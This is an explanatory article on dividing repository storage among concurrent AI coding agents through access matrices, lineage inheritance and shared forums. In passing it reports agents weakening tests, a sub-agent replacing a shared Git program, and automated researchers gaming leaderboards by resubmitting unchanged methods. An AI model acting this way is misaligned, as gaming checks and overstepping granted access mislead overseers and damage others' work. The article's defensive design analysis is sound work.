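# Dividing shared, private and read-only storage among AI agents that write code into one repository

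## How several AI agents come to share one repository

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, writing files and running commands. Software teams often run several agents on one project at the same time, all reading and writing the same repository. Someone has to decide which parts of it each agent may change. One approach is to divide the storage into a shared area, which every agent may read and where agents contribute code under stated rules; a system area, which agents may use but not change; and private areas, each writable by only one line of related agents. This division relies on two older technologies, version control and operating-system accounts.

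### What a coding agent does

A language model on its own only produces text. In a coding agent, a surrounding program (the harness, or scaffold) sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this cycle into three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

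An agent can have very few tools. The first agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had two, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. But a command can delete a directory, replace a program or rewrite a test, so the harm an agent can do depends less on how many tools it has than on what the computer allows its commands to do.

Each new session also starts without the memory of the last one. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes instructing his agents to maintain extensive notes and progress files, because each agent began in a fresh container (an isolated environment for running programs) and spent significant time finding its way around. Anything an agent needs from an earlier session has to be saved in a file, and another agent may be able to change that file.

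### Repositories, commits, branches, merges and clones

A repository holds a project's files and their recorded history. Git is the most common program for managing one. Git stores the history as commits, each a snapshot of all the project's files at one moment. Each commit also records an author, a date and its parents, the commit or commits that came before it. Work that an agent has committed is hard to lose, but Git doesn't protect edits that exist only in the working tree, the ordinary files on disk.

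A branch is a name that points to the latest commit on a line of development and moves forward with each new commit. Two agents can work on separate branches from the same starting point without disturbing each other, as long as each has its own working tree. An agent can get one by cloning, which copies the repository with its history, or by adding a worktree, which is an extra working directory attached to the same repository.

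Work on separate branches eventually has to be merged, which combines the changes made on each branch since they diverged. If both branches changed the same lines differently, Git reports a conflict that a person or an agent has to settle. Fetching gets commits from another repository, and pushing sends commits to it. According to Git's glossary, a push fails if the receiving branch has commits that the sender's branch lacks, so the sender normally fetches and merges before trying again.

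However, Git compares text, not meaning. If one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name in a different file, Git merges both changes without a conflict, but the program no longer builds. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists this as one of the ways agents' contributions collide, along with two agents doing the same task in different files.

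### What it means to run under an account

An operating system runs each program as one or more processes, each under an account. On Linux, each process has a numerical user ID and a set of group IDs, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks these IDs when the process tries to open a file. A process passes copies of its IDs to any process it starts. If an agent runs under an account named agent-a1, the tests it launches and the scripts it writes also run under that account. The exceptions are programs that an administrator has set up to run with another account's rights.

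Twelve agents under one account are a single user to the kernel, so ordinary file permissions cannot give them different access. The model may well follow a prompt instruction to leave the tests alone, but if it does not, the kernel applies only the account's permissions, which the prompt does not change. Security engineers use the word "principal" for an identity to which permissions are assigned. A principal can be an account for one agent, a whole lineage or a human.

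### Four routes to a shared repository

The simplest way for several agents to come to share a repository is for someone to set it up deliberately. In early 2026 Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents to write a C compiler from scratch. He created one central repository, and each agent cloned it into its own container, worked there and pushed the result back. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. No agent directed the others, and each picked what looked like the next obvious problem.

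Agents can also end up sharing a repository without anyone planning a team. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies programmers who work on separate tasks in the same code, each delegating to their own agent. An agent may not know that the others exist, yet the final repository has to satisfy every programmer's request.

Sometimes one agent starts the others. In a case from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), four sub-agents each wrote a separate module of a library during a migration task. The person who requested the migration had instructed one agent and may not have known that several were writing files.

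Automated search is the remaining way agents come to share a repository, and the one in which they can build on earlier agents' code. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), a supervising agent gives every search agent a new branch and worktree. The search agent can start from the original baseline or from an earlier agent's commit.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests, or proposals to merge a branch, that agents submitted to 2,807 repositories. In 1,129 of the repositories (40.2%), two or more of these pull requests were open at the same time. Those were evidently the busier repositories, since 79.4% of all the pull requests overlapped with another. The figures count open pull requests, which are what matter for merging, but they do not show how many agents were running at once, because a pull request can stay open for days after its agent has stopped.

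### Lineages and teams

A lineage is a series of agents or agent versions in which each successor inherits code, notes or settings from its predecessor. A clear early example is the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues, a program that improves coding agents by having them rewrite themselves and keeps the results in an archive.

The archive began with one agent. In each round the system chose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring but leaving every agent some chance. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and implemented it in a copy of its own code, which became the child. The system then tested the child on a set of programming tasks and added it to the archive if it still ran and could still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, rose from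 20.0% to 50.0%. These results are for models from 2024 and 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

The archive's structure has lasted better than its scores. Each edge in its family tree links an agent to the one that produced it, so a reader can trace any version back to the first. The best agent's ancestry included two points at which a child scored worse than its parent, and a system that kept only its current best version would have discarded those steps. Later systems kept the tree but changed how it grows. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine as the next step. It evaluates an agent partly by its descendants' performance. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) then let an agent revise itself after studying how an agent from another lineage had attempted the same task.

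What a parent agent passes to its child varies. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers of an agent: its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), its architecture (the harness and the workflow) and the model's parameters. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the agent's code and left the model frozen. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish the software an agent is building from the agent itself. This distinction matters for storage. Both consist of files and may contain code, but a repaired function in the project is the result of one task, whereas a revised note or tool in the agent affects every later task in which a successor uses it.

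Carlini's 16 agents were not lineages in this sense. They all ran in the same kind of loop on the same project. Some had special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation, but they got those roles from instructions, not descent. The agents left notes for their successors, but all of them drew on one common pool. A team like this may need private working space for each agent while it works, but it has no separately inherited notes to protect.

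Lineages are less clear-cut in practice than the definition suggests. All agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine descend from one ancestor, so the designer partly chooses where one lineage stops and another starts. *SwarmResearch* allows a branch to merge several parents, and if the resulting child needs a private area, the designer has to decide which lineage that area belongs to. Liu and colleagues assign the child of a comparison between two lineages to the lineage of the agent that was edited, which is workable for their own case. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling* uses "lineage" differently, for the history of branches in Git, which may not match the descent of agents because one agent can make many branches.

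### What each area is for

The shared area holds the agreed version of the project, and its rules exist to prevent lost work. When Carlini's agents reached the task of compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* describes a sub-agent that replaced a source file and the project's manifest in a shared output directory with versions that assumed a different layout. In both cases, the agents were not hostile and were doing their tasks as far as they could see.

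The system area holds what agents rely on and what others use to judge them, such as tests, build scripts and permission rules. An agent told to make a failing test pass can fix the code or weaken the test, and the result looks the same in a summary. Shared tools need the same protection. In another case from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, a sub-agent replaced the Git program it shared with other processes, and later checks that called Git ran the altered version. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite their own code but not the procedure that maintained the archive and selected parents.

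Private areas keep agents from interfering with each other's unfinished work. Code in the middle of a change often does not run. If a second agent edits it, the first loses track of its change, and if a second agent tests against it, the failures are unrelated to that agent's own task. Liu and colleagues also warn that a mistaken self-edit can persist in later descendants of an agent. Separate copies at least confine the mistake to one lineage.

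"Private" can mean that others cannot write to an area, or that they cannot read it. A lineage can let everyone read its notes while remaining the only one able to change them, which is enough to stop interference. Closing the notes to readers serves other purposes, such as preserving the independence of two lineages that are meant to try different approaches. But it also prevents comparisons like the cross-lineage one in the Mendel Gödel Machine, which depends on access to a record of the other lineage's attempt. Here, a private area is always closed to other lineages' writes, and may or may not be closed to their reads.

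### An example with twelve agents

Consider a project of 200 source files and twelve agents in three lineages, A, B and C, with four agents each. Lineage A began with agent A1. A2 started from a copy of A1's code, notes and settings, A3 from a copy of A2's, and A4 from a copy of A3's. Lineages B and C grew in the same way from B1 and C1. The older agents keep running alongside their successors, so all twelve may be at work at the same moment. Their storage consists of five directories:

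| Directory | Kind of area | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| /system | System | Tests, build scripts, permission rules |
| /shared | Shared | The agreed version of the 200 source files |
| /lineage/A | Private to A | A's unfinished changes, notes, settings and agent code |
| /lineage/B | Private to B | The same for B |
| /lineage/C | Private to C | The same for C |

An access matrix, a table of principals against stored objects, would state exactly what each of the twelve may do in each directory.

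Suppose agent B2 has to speed up the project's parser, which occupies three of the 200 files. B2 copies the current version from /shared into /lineage/B, makes its changes there and runs the tests from /system against them. When the tests pass, B2 publishes the work by moving it from the private area into /shared. If A3 has meanwhile changed one of the same three files, publishing without a check could cause a lost update, in which B2's version, based on an older copy, overwrites A3's change. The other agents in lineage B could have edited the unfinished parser at any point, because the private area belongs to the whole lineage. A3 could not have edited it, but might have been able to read it.

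## Deciding who may read and write what

The system must be able to tell agents A3 and B2 apart before it can let B2 change its unfinished parser and stop A3 from doing so. The designer therefore first chooses the principals, which are the identities that can hold permissions, then decides which operations need separate permissions, and finally fills in the access matrix.

### Choosing the principals

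Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), treat the principal as the unit of accountability. Agents that share a principal have the same permissions, and a log cannot show which of them acted.

Giving each agent its own principal preserves the most distinctions, though the system still cannot tell A2 from a test that A2 starts, or one session of A2 from the next. Someone also has to add a principal whenever a lineage gains a successor. One principal per lineage avoids that work, because a new agent A5 would act as lineage A. But if a faulty setting turns up in /lineage/A, the owner cannot tell from the log which of the four agents wrote it, or suspend A3 without suspending the other three.

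Principals based on roles, such as tester or documentation writer, suit a team like Carlini's, in which agents had jobs but did not belong to lineages. A system that has only roles cannot distinguish a tester in lineage A from a tester in lineage B, so it cannot give either lineage a private area. The coarsest choice is to run every agent as its human owner. The owner's edits then look the same as the agents', and every agent can do whatever the owner can, including changing permissions.

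The safest choice is usually to give each agent its own principal and to group agents by lineage and role. The owner can then give permissions to a group while the log records which agent acted, since that detail can't be recovered later if the system never recorded it.

An agent also must not be able to impersonate another principal. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes a system in which process 6389 sends the message 31, 45, 9 and the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system adds the first number, so the sender cannot forge it. Any agent that can edit a file can type a line at the top naming A2 as the writer, so such a line does not prove that A2 wrote the file.

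### Why one write permission is too coarse

"Write" covers at least six operations, and they do different kinds of damage when they go wrong.

| Letter | Operation | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Create | B2 adds a new benchmark file | The build picks up a file nobody reviewed |
| A | Append | A3 adds a line to the lineage's notes | The new line is false |
| M | Modify | B2 rewrites a parser function | Another agent's change disappears, or a test becomes weaker |
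| D | Delete | C1 removes unused code | The code was in use |
| P | Publish | B2 submits finished work for the shared area | Every agent receives a faulty change |
| G | Grant | The owner lets lineage C read A's notes | The recipient gains any of the operations above |

Every agent has to add to the log of agents' actions, but an agent that can also modify the log can remove the record of its own mistake. Permission to create tests should likewise be separate from permission to modify them, since agents can usefully add new tests without changing existing ones. Even permission to create files should be granted with some care, because a new configuration file can change how the existing tests run.

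Publishing should require its own permission because an agent that is allowed to edit a file may still produce an edit that others should not receive. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that, for agents' memories, rules about who may read and write do not settle which private memories should become shared and lasting. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) separates editing from publishing by giving a colleague who loads a shared workspace a draft to edit, which leaves the published version unchanged. Stewards can edit published work, while viewers can query it and add their own data but cannot modify the base workspace.

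Permission to grant is the most powerful of the six. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with the question of whether a user, O'Hara, could ever access file X. To answer it, one has to check O'Hara's current access, whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that controls agents' access to resources, including Git. A Git operation that the runtime classes as destructive requires delete permission, administrative permission and a single-use human approval. Permission to write ordinary files does not include permission over Git's own records.

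A rule against writing to a file has to cover every tool that can change the file. *AuthorityLens* (2026) audits OpenCode, a coding agent with several preset modes. The "plan" mode denies the built-in editing tool but allows shell commands, which can also change files.

### Filling in the access matrix

Lampson's access matrix has a row for each domain *d* and a column for each object *x*. A domain is a context in which a process has certain powers, and corresponds to a principal here. The cell A[*d*, *x*] lists what *d* may do to *x*, such as read or write. An empty cell means no access.

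He also gave rules for changing the cells. A domain that owns an object can add any permission for that object to any row. A domain that controls another domain can remove permissions from that domain's row. A domain can also copy a permission it holds into another row, but only if the permission carries a copy flag. The flag makes it possible to give an untested program access without letting it pass that access on. The same concern applies to agents, so in the example below no agent's permissions carry the flag.

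The example has 14 principals (twelve agents, a gatekeeper and a human owner) and 5 directories, so the full table would have 70 cells. Agents in the same lineage have identical permissions, so the table groups them four to a row. R means read and includes running programs. M includes A. (R) marks optional read access across lineages.

| Principal | /system | /shared | /lineage/A | /lineage/B | /lineage/C |
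|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 (each) | R | R P | R C M D | (R) | (R) |
| B1, B2, B3, B4 (each) | R | R P | (R) | R C M D | (R) |
| C1, C2, C3, C4 (each) | R | R P | (R) | (R) | R C M D |
| Gatekeeper | R | R C M D | R | R | R |
| Human owner | R C M D G | R P G | R G | R G | R G |

A designer can check a matrix by tracing a task through it. To work on the parser, B2 needs R on /shared and /system; R, C and M on /lineage/B; and P to submit the result. The gatekeeper then reads the submission and modifies three files in /shared. B2 never needs direct write access to /shared or /system. The trace also reveals a problem with test programs. Many save temporary files beside the tests, which would fail here, so the designer has to direct those files to /lineage/B.

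The columns, like the rows, can be too coarse. Saltzer and Schroeder compare objects that share one protection to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. Because /lineage/A includes agent code, this matrix lets A1 rewrite A4's code. If the column were split, notes could go in an append-only file, and each agent could have a working directory that only it can modify. But more columns mean more rules to get wrong, and the first of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles is to keep the mechanism small and simple.

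Systems rarely store the whole matrix, since most cells in a large matrix are empty. Lampson describes two ways of storing only the filled cells. A capability list stores a principal's row, which makes it easy to find everything B2 can do. An access control list stores an object's column, which makes it easy to find every principal that can change /shared. Ordinary file permissions are closer to access control lists.

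### Testing the cells against the 1975 principles

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one needs a closer look. Four of the principles apply directly to the matrix.

Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions that its job requires. The matrix still allows more than this, since B2's task involves three files but B2 can submit changes to any of the 200. Agent libOS can add a limit for the current task, and an operation must then fall within both the agent's standing permissions and that limit. B2 could keep its general permission to publish while its current task is limited to the parser. The drawback is that B2 has to stop and ask if it turns out to need a fourth file.

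Access should be denied by default, so a new directory or a new lineage D should start with empty cells. If the owner forgets to grant a permission, an agent gets an error and someone soon notices, whereas a forgotten prohibition causes no error and the gap may stay open for months.

Saltzer and Schroeder require the system to check every access, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They are also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. If the system checks B2's permissions only at the start of a session, B2 keeps them until the session ends, even if the owner revokes them. But cutting off access immediately can interrupt B2 halfway through a change, so the designer has to decide which problem is worse.

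Where the check takes place also matters. Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks on Agent libOS, which checks each operation at the point where it touches a resource, and found no unauthorized effects among 119. A plain wrapper around the tools let through 20 unauthorized effects among 29, and a wrapper that asked for confirmation let through 20 among 64. Zhang deliberately left components out of the comparison systems, so the figures show what happens when those checks are missing, but they are weak evidence of how secure any real product is.

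Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different parties, so that no single accident or deception is enough to unlock access. In the matrix, B2 can submit a change, but only the gatekeeper can write it into /shared. Asking B3 to approve B2's work would be a weaker safeguard because B3 inherited B2's code and notes, and a mistake in those notes could lead both agents to the same wrong conclusion.

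### What a successor inherits

Suppose A5 starts from a copy of A4's code, notes and settings. If the settings include A4's access token, A5 can act as A4, and A5's work will appear in the log as A4's. Someone has to decide what to copy and what to issue new.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Code Is the Body*, separate an agent's body (code, prompts, tools, skills, policies and tests) from its private state (memories, credentials, logs and queues). Their program, Genesis, creates a child agent from a parent's body without passing on the parent's private state. It first checks that the parent's tracked files have no uncommitted changes. It then copies the files that the parent declares as its body, writes a new identity and mission, and runs the inherited tests. It commits the child only if the tests pass.

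Zhao and Zhao built this system and used it to create a line of four agents, each descended from the last. Genesis passed all 29 of its tests, and the newest agent passed all 753 of its tests. Most of the tests used simulated services, and no parent had more than one child. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that the component that edits agents' code has wider file access than a production system should allow. Their evidence supports the copying procedure but does not show that the procedure would contain an agent that tried to get around it.

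In the twelve-agent example, leaving out all memories would defeat much of the purpose of a lineage, since successors are supposed to carry the notes forward. The notes can stay in /lineage/A, where A5 can read them under its own identity, and only the credentials have to be new.

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a gateway through which each human owner decides which lineages to draw on, what data to share and when to upgrade. A new agent can inherit verified skills, prompts and tests, but not raw private conversations, login sessions or signing keys. Yang presents this as a position paper and reports no implementation.

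Of the three, only Agent libOS covers starting a copy from an old saved state. Suppose the owner saves A2 on Monday, revokes one of its permissions on Tuesday and starts a copy from Monday's version on Wednesday. The runtime compares the saved permissions with the current ones and drops any that the owner has revoked, so the copy does not regain the one revoked on Tuesday. When Zhang switched off the mechanism that narrows permissions during copying, one of 120 effects in the scripted tasks was unauthorized. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that the other checks can miss an unauthorized effect.

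| Proposal | Identity | Memory | Credentials and permissions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Zhao | New | Starts empty | Credentials excluded; a human controls external permissions | Built; one line of four agents |
| Yang | New, with new keys | New, apart from approved skills and prompts | Credentials excluded; permissions limited by parents and owner | Argued for only |
| Zhang | New process identity | Copied from the saved state | Checked again; revoked permissions dropped | Built; scripted tests and a small set of model runs |

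### When a lineage forks, merges or ends

Suppose lineage A splits into one branch that works on speed and another that works on readability. Both can keep permission to read /system without any loss of control. But copying a numeric limit to both branches raises the total allowed. If lineage A may submit 100 changes a day and each branch inherits that limit, together they may submit 200.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) prevents this by limiting the children's combined budget to what their predecessor had left. A fork ends the predecessor and replaces it with two or more children. The paper's reference implementation also assigns each type of protected action to only one child. In *L3M* (2026), a harness and runtime for agents that extend themselves, the parent keeps running and lends the child part of its budget. The child can have only permissions that the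 parent has. This fits the twelve-agent example better, because its older agents continue to work beside their successors.

If both branches keep writing to the private directory, /lineage/A, they will soon interfere with each other's unfinished work. A simple solution is to make that directory read-only and give each branch its own new private directory.

Merging lineages is riskier, because permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous when combined. Suppose the owner has made two exceptions to the matrix, allowing lineage A to modify the speed tests and lineage B to publish parser changes without human review. Neither lineage can both weaken a speed test and publish slow code that then passes it, but a child with the permissions of both can. The merge would remove a separation of privilege without anyone having decided to remove it.

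Yang therefore starts the child with no more than the permissions that both parents have and the owner approves:

P(child) ⊆ P(parent A) ∩ P(parent B) ∩ P(approved by owner)

Under the original matrix, a child of A4 and B3 could read /system and both read and publish to /shared. It could not write to either parent's private area, because neither parent can write to the other's. It would have nowhere to save its work, so the owner would need to create a directory for it. Agent libOS treats such a case separately, since permission over new storage gives an agent no extra power over anything that already existed.

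The main objection to the intersection is that it can leave the child unable to do the job it was made for. If one parent may edit only documentation and the other only the parser, their child may edit neither. The owner then has to grant the missing permissions, which takes time but makes combining them a deliberate choice. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* is stricter. Its core rules don't allow merges with several parents, which require a separate procedure with its own controls. Yang's rule is more useful to a designer who wants merges, but it is untested.

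When *L3M* retires an agent, it also retires all of that agent's descendants. This makes sense for temporary helpers, which have no purpose once their parent is retired, but it would be a mistake in lineage A, where the owner may retire A1 precisely because A4 does the job better. The system should therefore have separate operations for retiring one agent and ending a lineage. To end lineage C, the owner would revoke its permissions to write and publish but keep /lineage/C as a readable record. The names C1 to C4 should not be reused, because a new agent called C1 could inherit leftover permissions, and readers of the log could mistake its entries for those of the old C1.

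### Permissions that follow the information

Limiting a merged child's permissions does not remove information already in the notes it inherited. If A4 once read lineage B's private files and summarized them in /lineage/A, anyone who can read the summary learns something about B's files, because the directory's permissions do not reflect where the information came from.

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe a system for several human users, who call on agents that use resources such as databases. The system records which users may call which agents and which agents may use which resources, and both sets of permissions can change. It keeps each memory in either a private store for one user or a shared store, with a permanent record of the memory's time, its user, the agents that contributed and the resources they used.

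When agent *a* works for user *u* at time *t*, it can retrieve a memory *m* only if both of these conditions hold:

agents(*m*) ⊆ agents that *u* may call at *t*
resources(*m*) ⊆ resources that *a* may use at *t*

A single forbidden contributor or resource blocks the memory. In the repository, the rule on resources would hide A4's summary from A3 whenever A3 lacked permission to read /lineage/B, even though the summary is in A's own directory. The summary would become available again if the owner restored that permission.

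Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the design in three settings with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In the first, five users with full access asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of the questions overlapped between users, sharing memories cut calls to the article databases by up to 61% compared with separate memories, and average accuracy stayed above 0.90. In the second, four business roles had unequal access, and even partial sharing reduced calls. These 200 questions had no reference answers, so the experiment could not measure the accuracy of the answers. In the third, the researchers added permissions and then withdrew them while repeating 100 science questions. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources their current permissions allowed.

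The savings were measured with simulated users whose questions were designed to overlap, and the agents were retrieving facts, not editing source files. A team whose agents work on unrelated parts of a repository would probably save less. The access rule is more relevant to code than the 61% figure, but it depends on complete records. If A4 reads a file through a shell command that the system does not log, the resulting note will not list that file as a source, and the rule cannot block the note.

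A system can also rewrite a memory instead of withholding it. In the experiments, a language model could redact or paraphrase memories before storing them. Rezazadeh and colleagues concede that such a model may sometimes breach the policy, so redaction protects memories less reliably than the fixed check on sources. *AIM* (2026) has a language model classify memories as private or shared, but enforces access in the index that the system searches. A wrong classification can still expose a memory.

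Later tests suggest that controlled sharing remains difficult. *GateMem* (2026) used 91 long, multi-party episodes and 2,218 hidden checks to measure whether agents gave useful answers, respected access limits and forgot deleted information. These aims consistently conflicted across the systems tested.

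## Deciding whether agents may read each other's private work

The access matrix for the twelve agents marks reading across lineages as optional, so the designer still has to decide whether A3 may look inside /lineage/B. Reading can change what an agent does next, even though it overwrites nothing. A3 might see B2's half-finished parser and avoid repeating the work, or might copy a mistake from it. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that agents do better when they share results, but in nearly all of them the agents shared work they had already submitted or posted, which does not require access to anyone's private area.

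### What agents gain from submitted work

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents work on the same problem for hours, each editing files in its own worktree. Symbolic links in every worktree point to shared folders of attempts, notes and skills stored elsewhere. An attempt is a version of the solution submitted for scoring. Notes record what agents have learned, and skills are reusable procedures, often with scripts. When an agent submits an attempt, the system commits the files, runs a grader that agents cannot inspect, and records the score, the author and the parent commit. Any agent can then study the attempt or reset its own worktree to the attempt's commit.

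One of the hardest tests was to speed up a kernel, here a small, performance-critical routine. The original took 147,734 cycles on a simulated processor, and the best known version took 1,363. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 1,350 cycles. Four agents that shared their work reached 1,103.

In the four-agent run, 36% of the 596 attempts started from another agent's commit, and these produced 66% of the new best scores. Of the attempts that started from another agent's commit, 17% set a new best score, compared with about 5% of the remaining attempts and 9% of all attempts.

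These figures are correlations. The agents chose which commits to build on and probably favoured strong ones. An attempt that starts from the current best version is also more likely to beat it, whoever wrote that version. The 66% follows from the other three percentages, so it is not separate evidence. On a second task, packing shapes into a grid, only about eight attempts started from another agent's code, and half of them improved the score.

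Qu and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to showing cause. Four agents that shared their work beat the best of four agents that ran independently on all three tasks. The two groups may not have done the same amount of work, though. The four-agent kernel run used 596 evaluations, whereas four runs as long as the single-agent one would have used 224. Runs continued until progress stalled, so sharing may have helped partly by prolonging the search.

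In another experiment, a single agent was prevented from writing notes and skills, and its kernel result worsened from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles. This shows the value of an agent's own notes, but the experiment did not test whether reading another agent's notes helps.

In CORAL, agents read submitted attempts, including failed ones, and notes in the common folder. In their account of the implementation, Qu and colleagues describe no agent reading unfinished files in another worktree, and no permission that would have prevented it. Such reading may have been possible, because the worktrees sat side by side in one directory and the agents could run shell commands. The study therefore supports publishing work early and often, including failures, but it doesn't show whether A3 would benefit from seeing B2's parser halfway through a change.

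### One reader with access to everything

Agents may also benefit from work they never read themselves. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that improve by rewriting their own harness, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In one run, the versions taken together solved 9 more of 60 tasks than the best single version. The knowledge needed for those tasks existed but was scattered across the versions.

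The Population-Centered Evolution (PCE) method adds a step before an agent is revised. A separate agent compares the records of all the versions that have attempted a task. It reports how many succeeded and failed, a possible reason for the difference, and which files to look at. A diagnosing agent then checks that reason against the code of the version chosen as parent and proposes one change.

One task had records from 17 versions, of which 6 had solved it, 10 had submitted an empty patch and 1 had changed only tests. Some earlier versions had allowed more retries, but this had not reliably helped. The diagnosing agent found that the parent version could finish without checking whether it had produced a patch, and the child version added that check.

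The best agents from PCE solved 72.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 68.9% for the best agents from the comparison system, in which only the selected parents shared their records. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers six programming languages, the figures were 96.7% and 90.8%. Both systems used the same models, starting harness and number of generations. PCE used 36% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on SWE-bench Verified and 59% fewer on Polyglot.

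Summarizing each version separately did not have the same effect. On Polyglot, runs that used separate summaries, or only the parents' records, ended with best scores between 90.0% and 93.3%. Runs that compared versions in any way ended between 98.3% and 100%. Yan and colleagues tested this on only one benchmark, but the result suggests that the benefit came from comparing the records and not simply from having more of them.

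Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, with the decisive facts spread across the group. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every case.

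One reader with access to all three lineages might therefore be more useful than having the twelve agents browse each other's directories. It would be a fifteenth principal, with permission to read every private area and to write a report that all the agents can see. It would also be a single point of failure, since an error in its report would reach every agent.

### Shared forums

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The copies closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best that the strong model could achieve, while two human researchers closed 23%. Anthropic reported no run without the forum, so the result does not show how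 much sharing contributed.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner did remove the forum in a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Five agents at a time developed training methods to correct flaws in small models, and they posted each result to the forum with a copy of the code. One flaw was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it.

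Chen and colleagues call this result suggestive because each condition had only one run. Another reason for caution is that the figure for the complete system was 23.3% in this test but 29.4% in the test of removing the literature review, a difference about as large as the forum's apparent contribution.

In the largest of these experiments, 45 agents looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and they used a shared forum to coordinate and review each other's findings. Anthropic reports that agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities in 27 million tokens. Agents working alone found 21 in 6.5 million tokens, which is about a third as many per token.

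Anthropic had told the lone agents to search each project's core directories, but roughly half of the vulnerabilities the group found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the group and the lone agents found about the same number per token. The group's advantage may therefore have come from choosing where to look, not from reading the forum. The group and the lone agents had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, which is a reason to run some agents independently even when a forum is available.

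### Convergence on one idea

Agents that read each other's work may all adopt the same approach and so share any limits it has. Suppose lineages A, B and C each have a 30% chance of finding a good parser design. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If B and C copy A's first idea, the chance stays at 30%.

However, agents can converge without reading each other's work. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch with the same name. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used the same basic technique, which they attribute to the dominant literature. Closing the private areas to other agents would not have prevented either case. Giving each of the nine researchers a different starting point did help. When Anthropic left this out,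 they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

The island model, an older method from evolutionary search, balances independence and sharing by dividing a population into groups that develop separately and occasionally copying a few members from one group to another. The designer chooses how often this happens, how many members are copied and which groups receive them. The three lineages could work as islands, each using its own private area for, say, ten rounds before the others see its best result. More frequent exchange spreads good ideas sooner but leaves less time for different ones to develop.

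Convergence is not always harmful. In a longer PCE run, all the best agents descended from one early lineage, which had a perfect score by the second generation. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the variety of ideas and the final results. Both studies had tests that could quickly separate good work from bad. Variety matters more when the tests miss important faults, because lineages with different designs are less likely to share a fault.

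### Copied errors

Suppose B2's parser mishandles empty files, and A3 copies the relevant function. The fault is now in two lineages, so comparing their output no longer reveals it. To remove it, someone first has to find every copy, which depends on good records of where code was copied from.

A public score does not guarantee that work is sound. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents proposed. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The check for cheating came after each run, so other agents could see the results and build on them before then. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard.

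Agents also tend to trust their sources too much. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have spotted the contradictions, but its instructions didn't warn it that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

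A3 should therefore treat code from another lineage as untested, even if B's notes say it works, and run the tests from /system against its own copy. A3 would then have test results to rely on instead of B's claim, though the tests could still miss faults.

### Hostile instructions and the reproduction number

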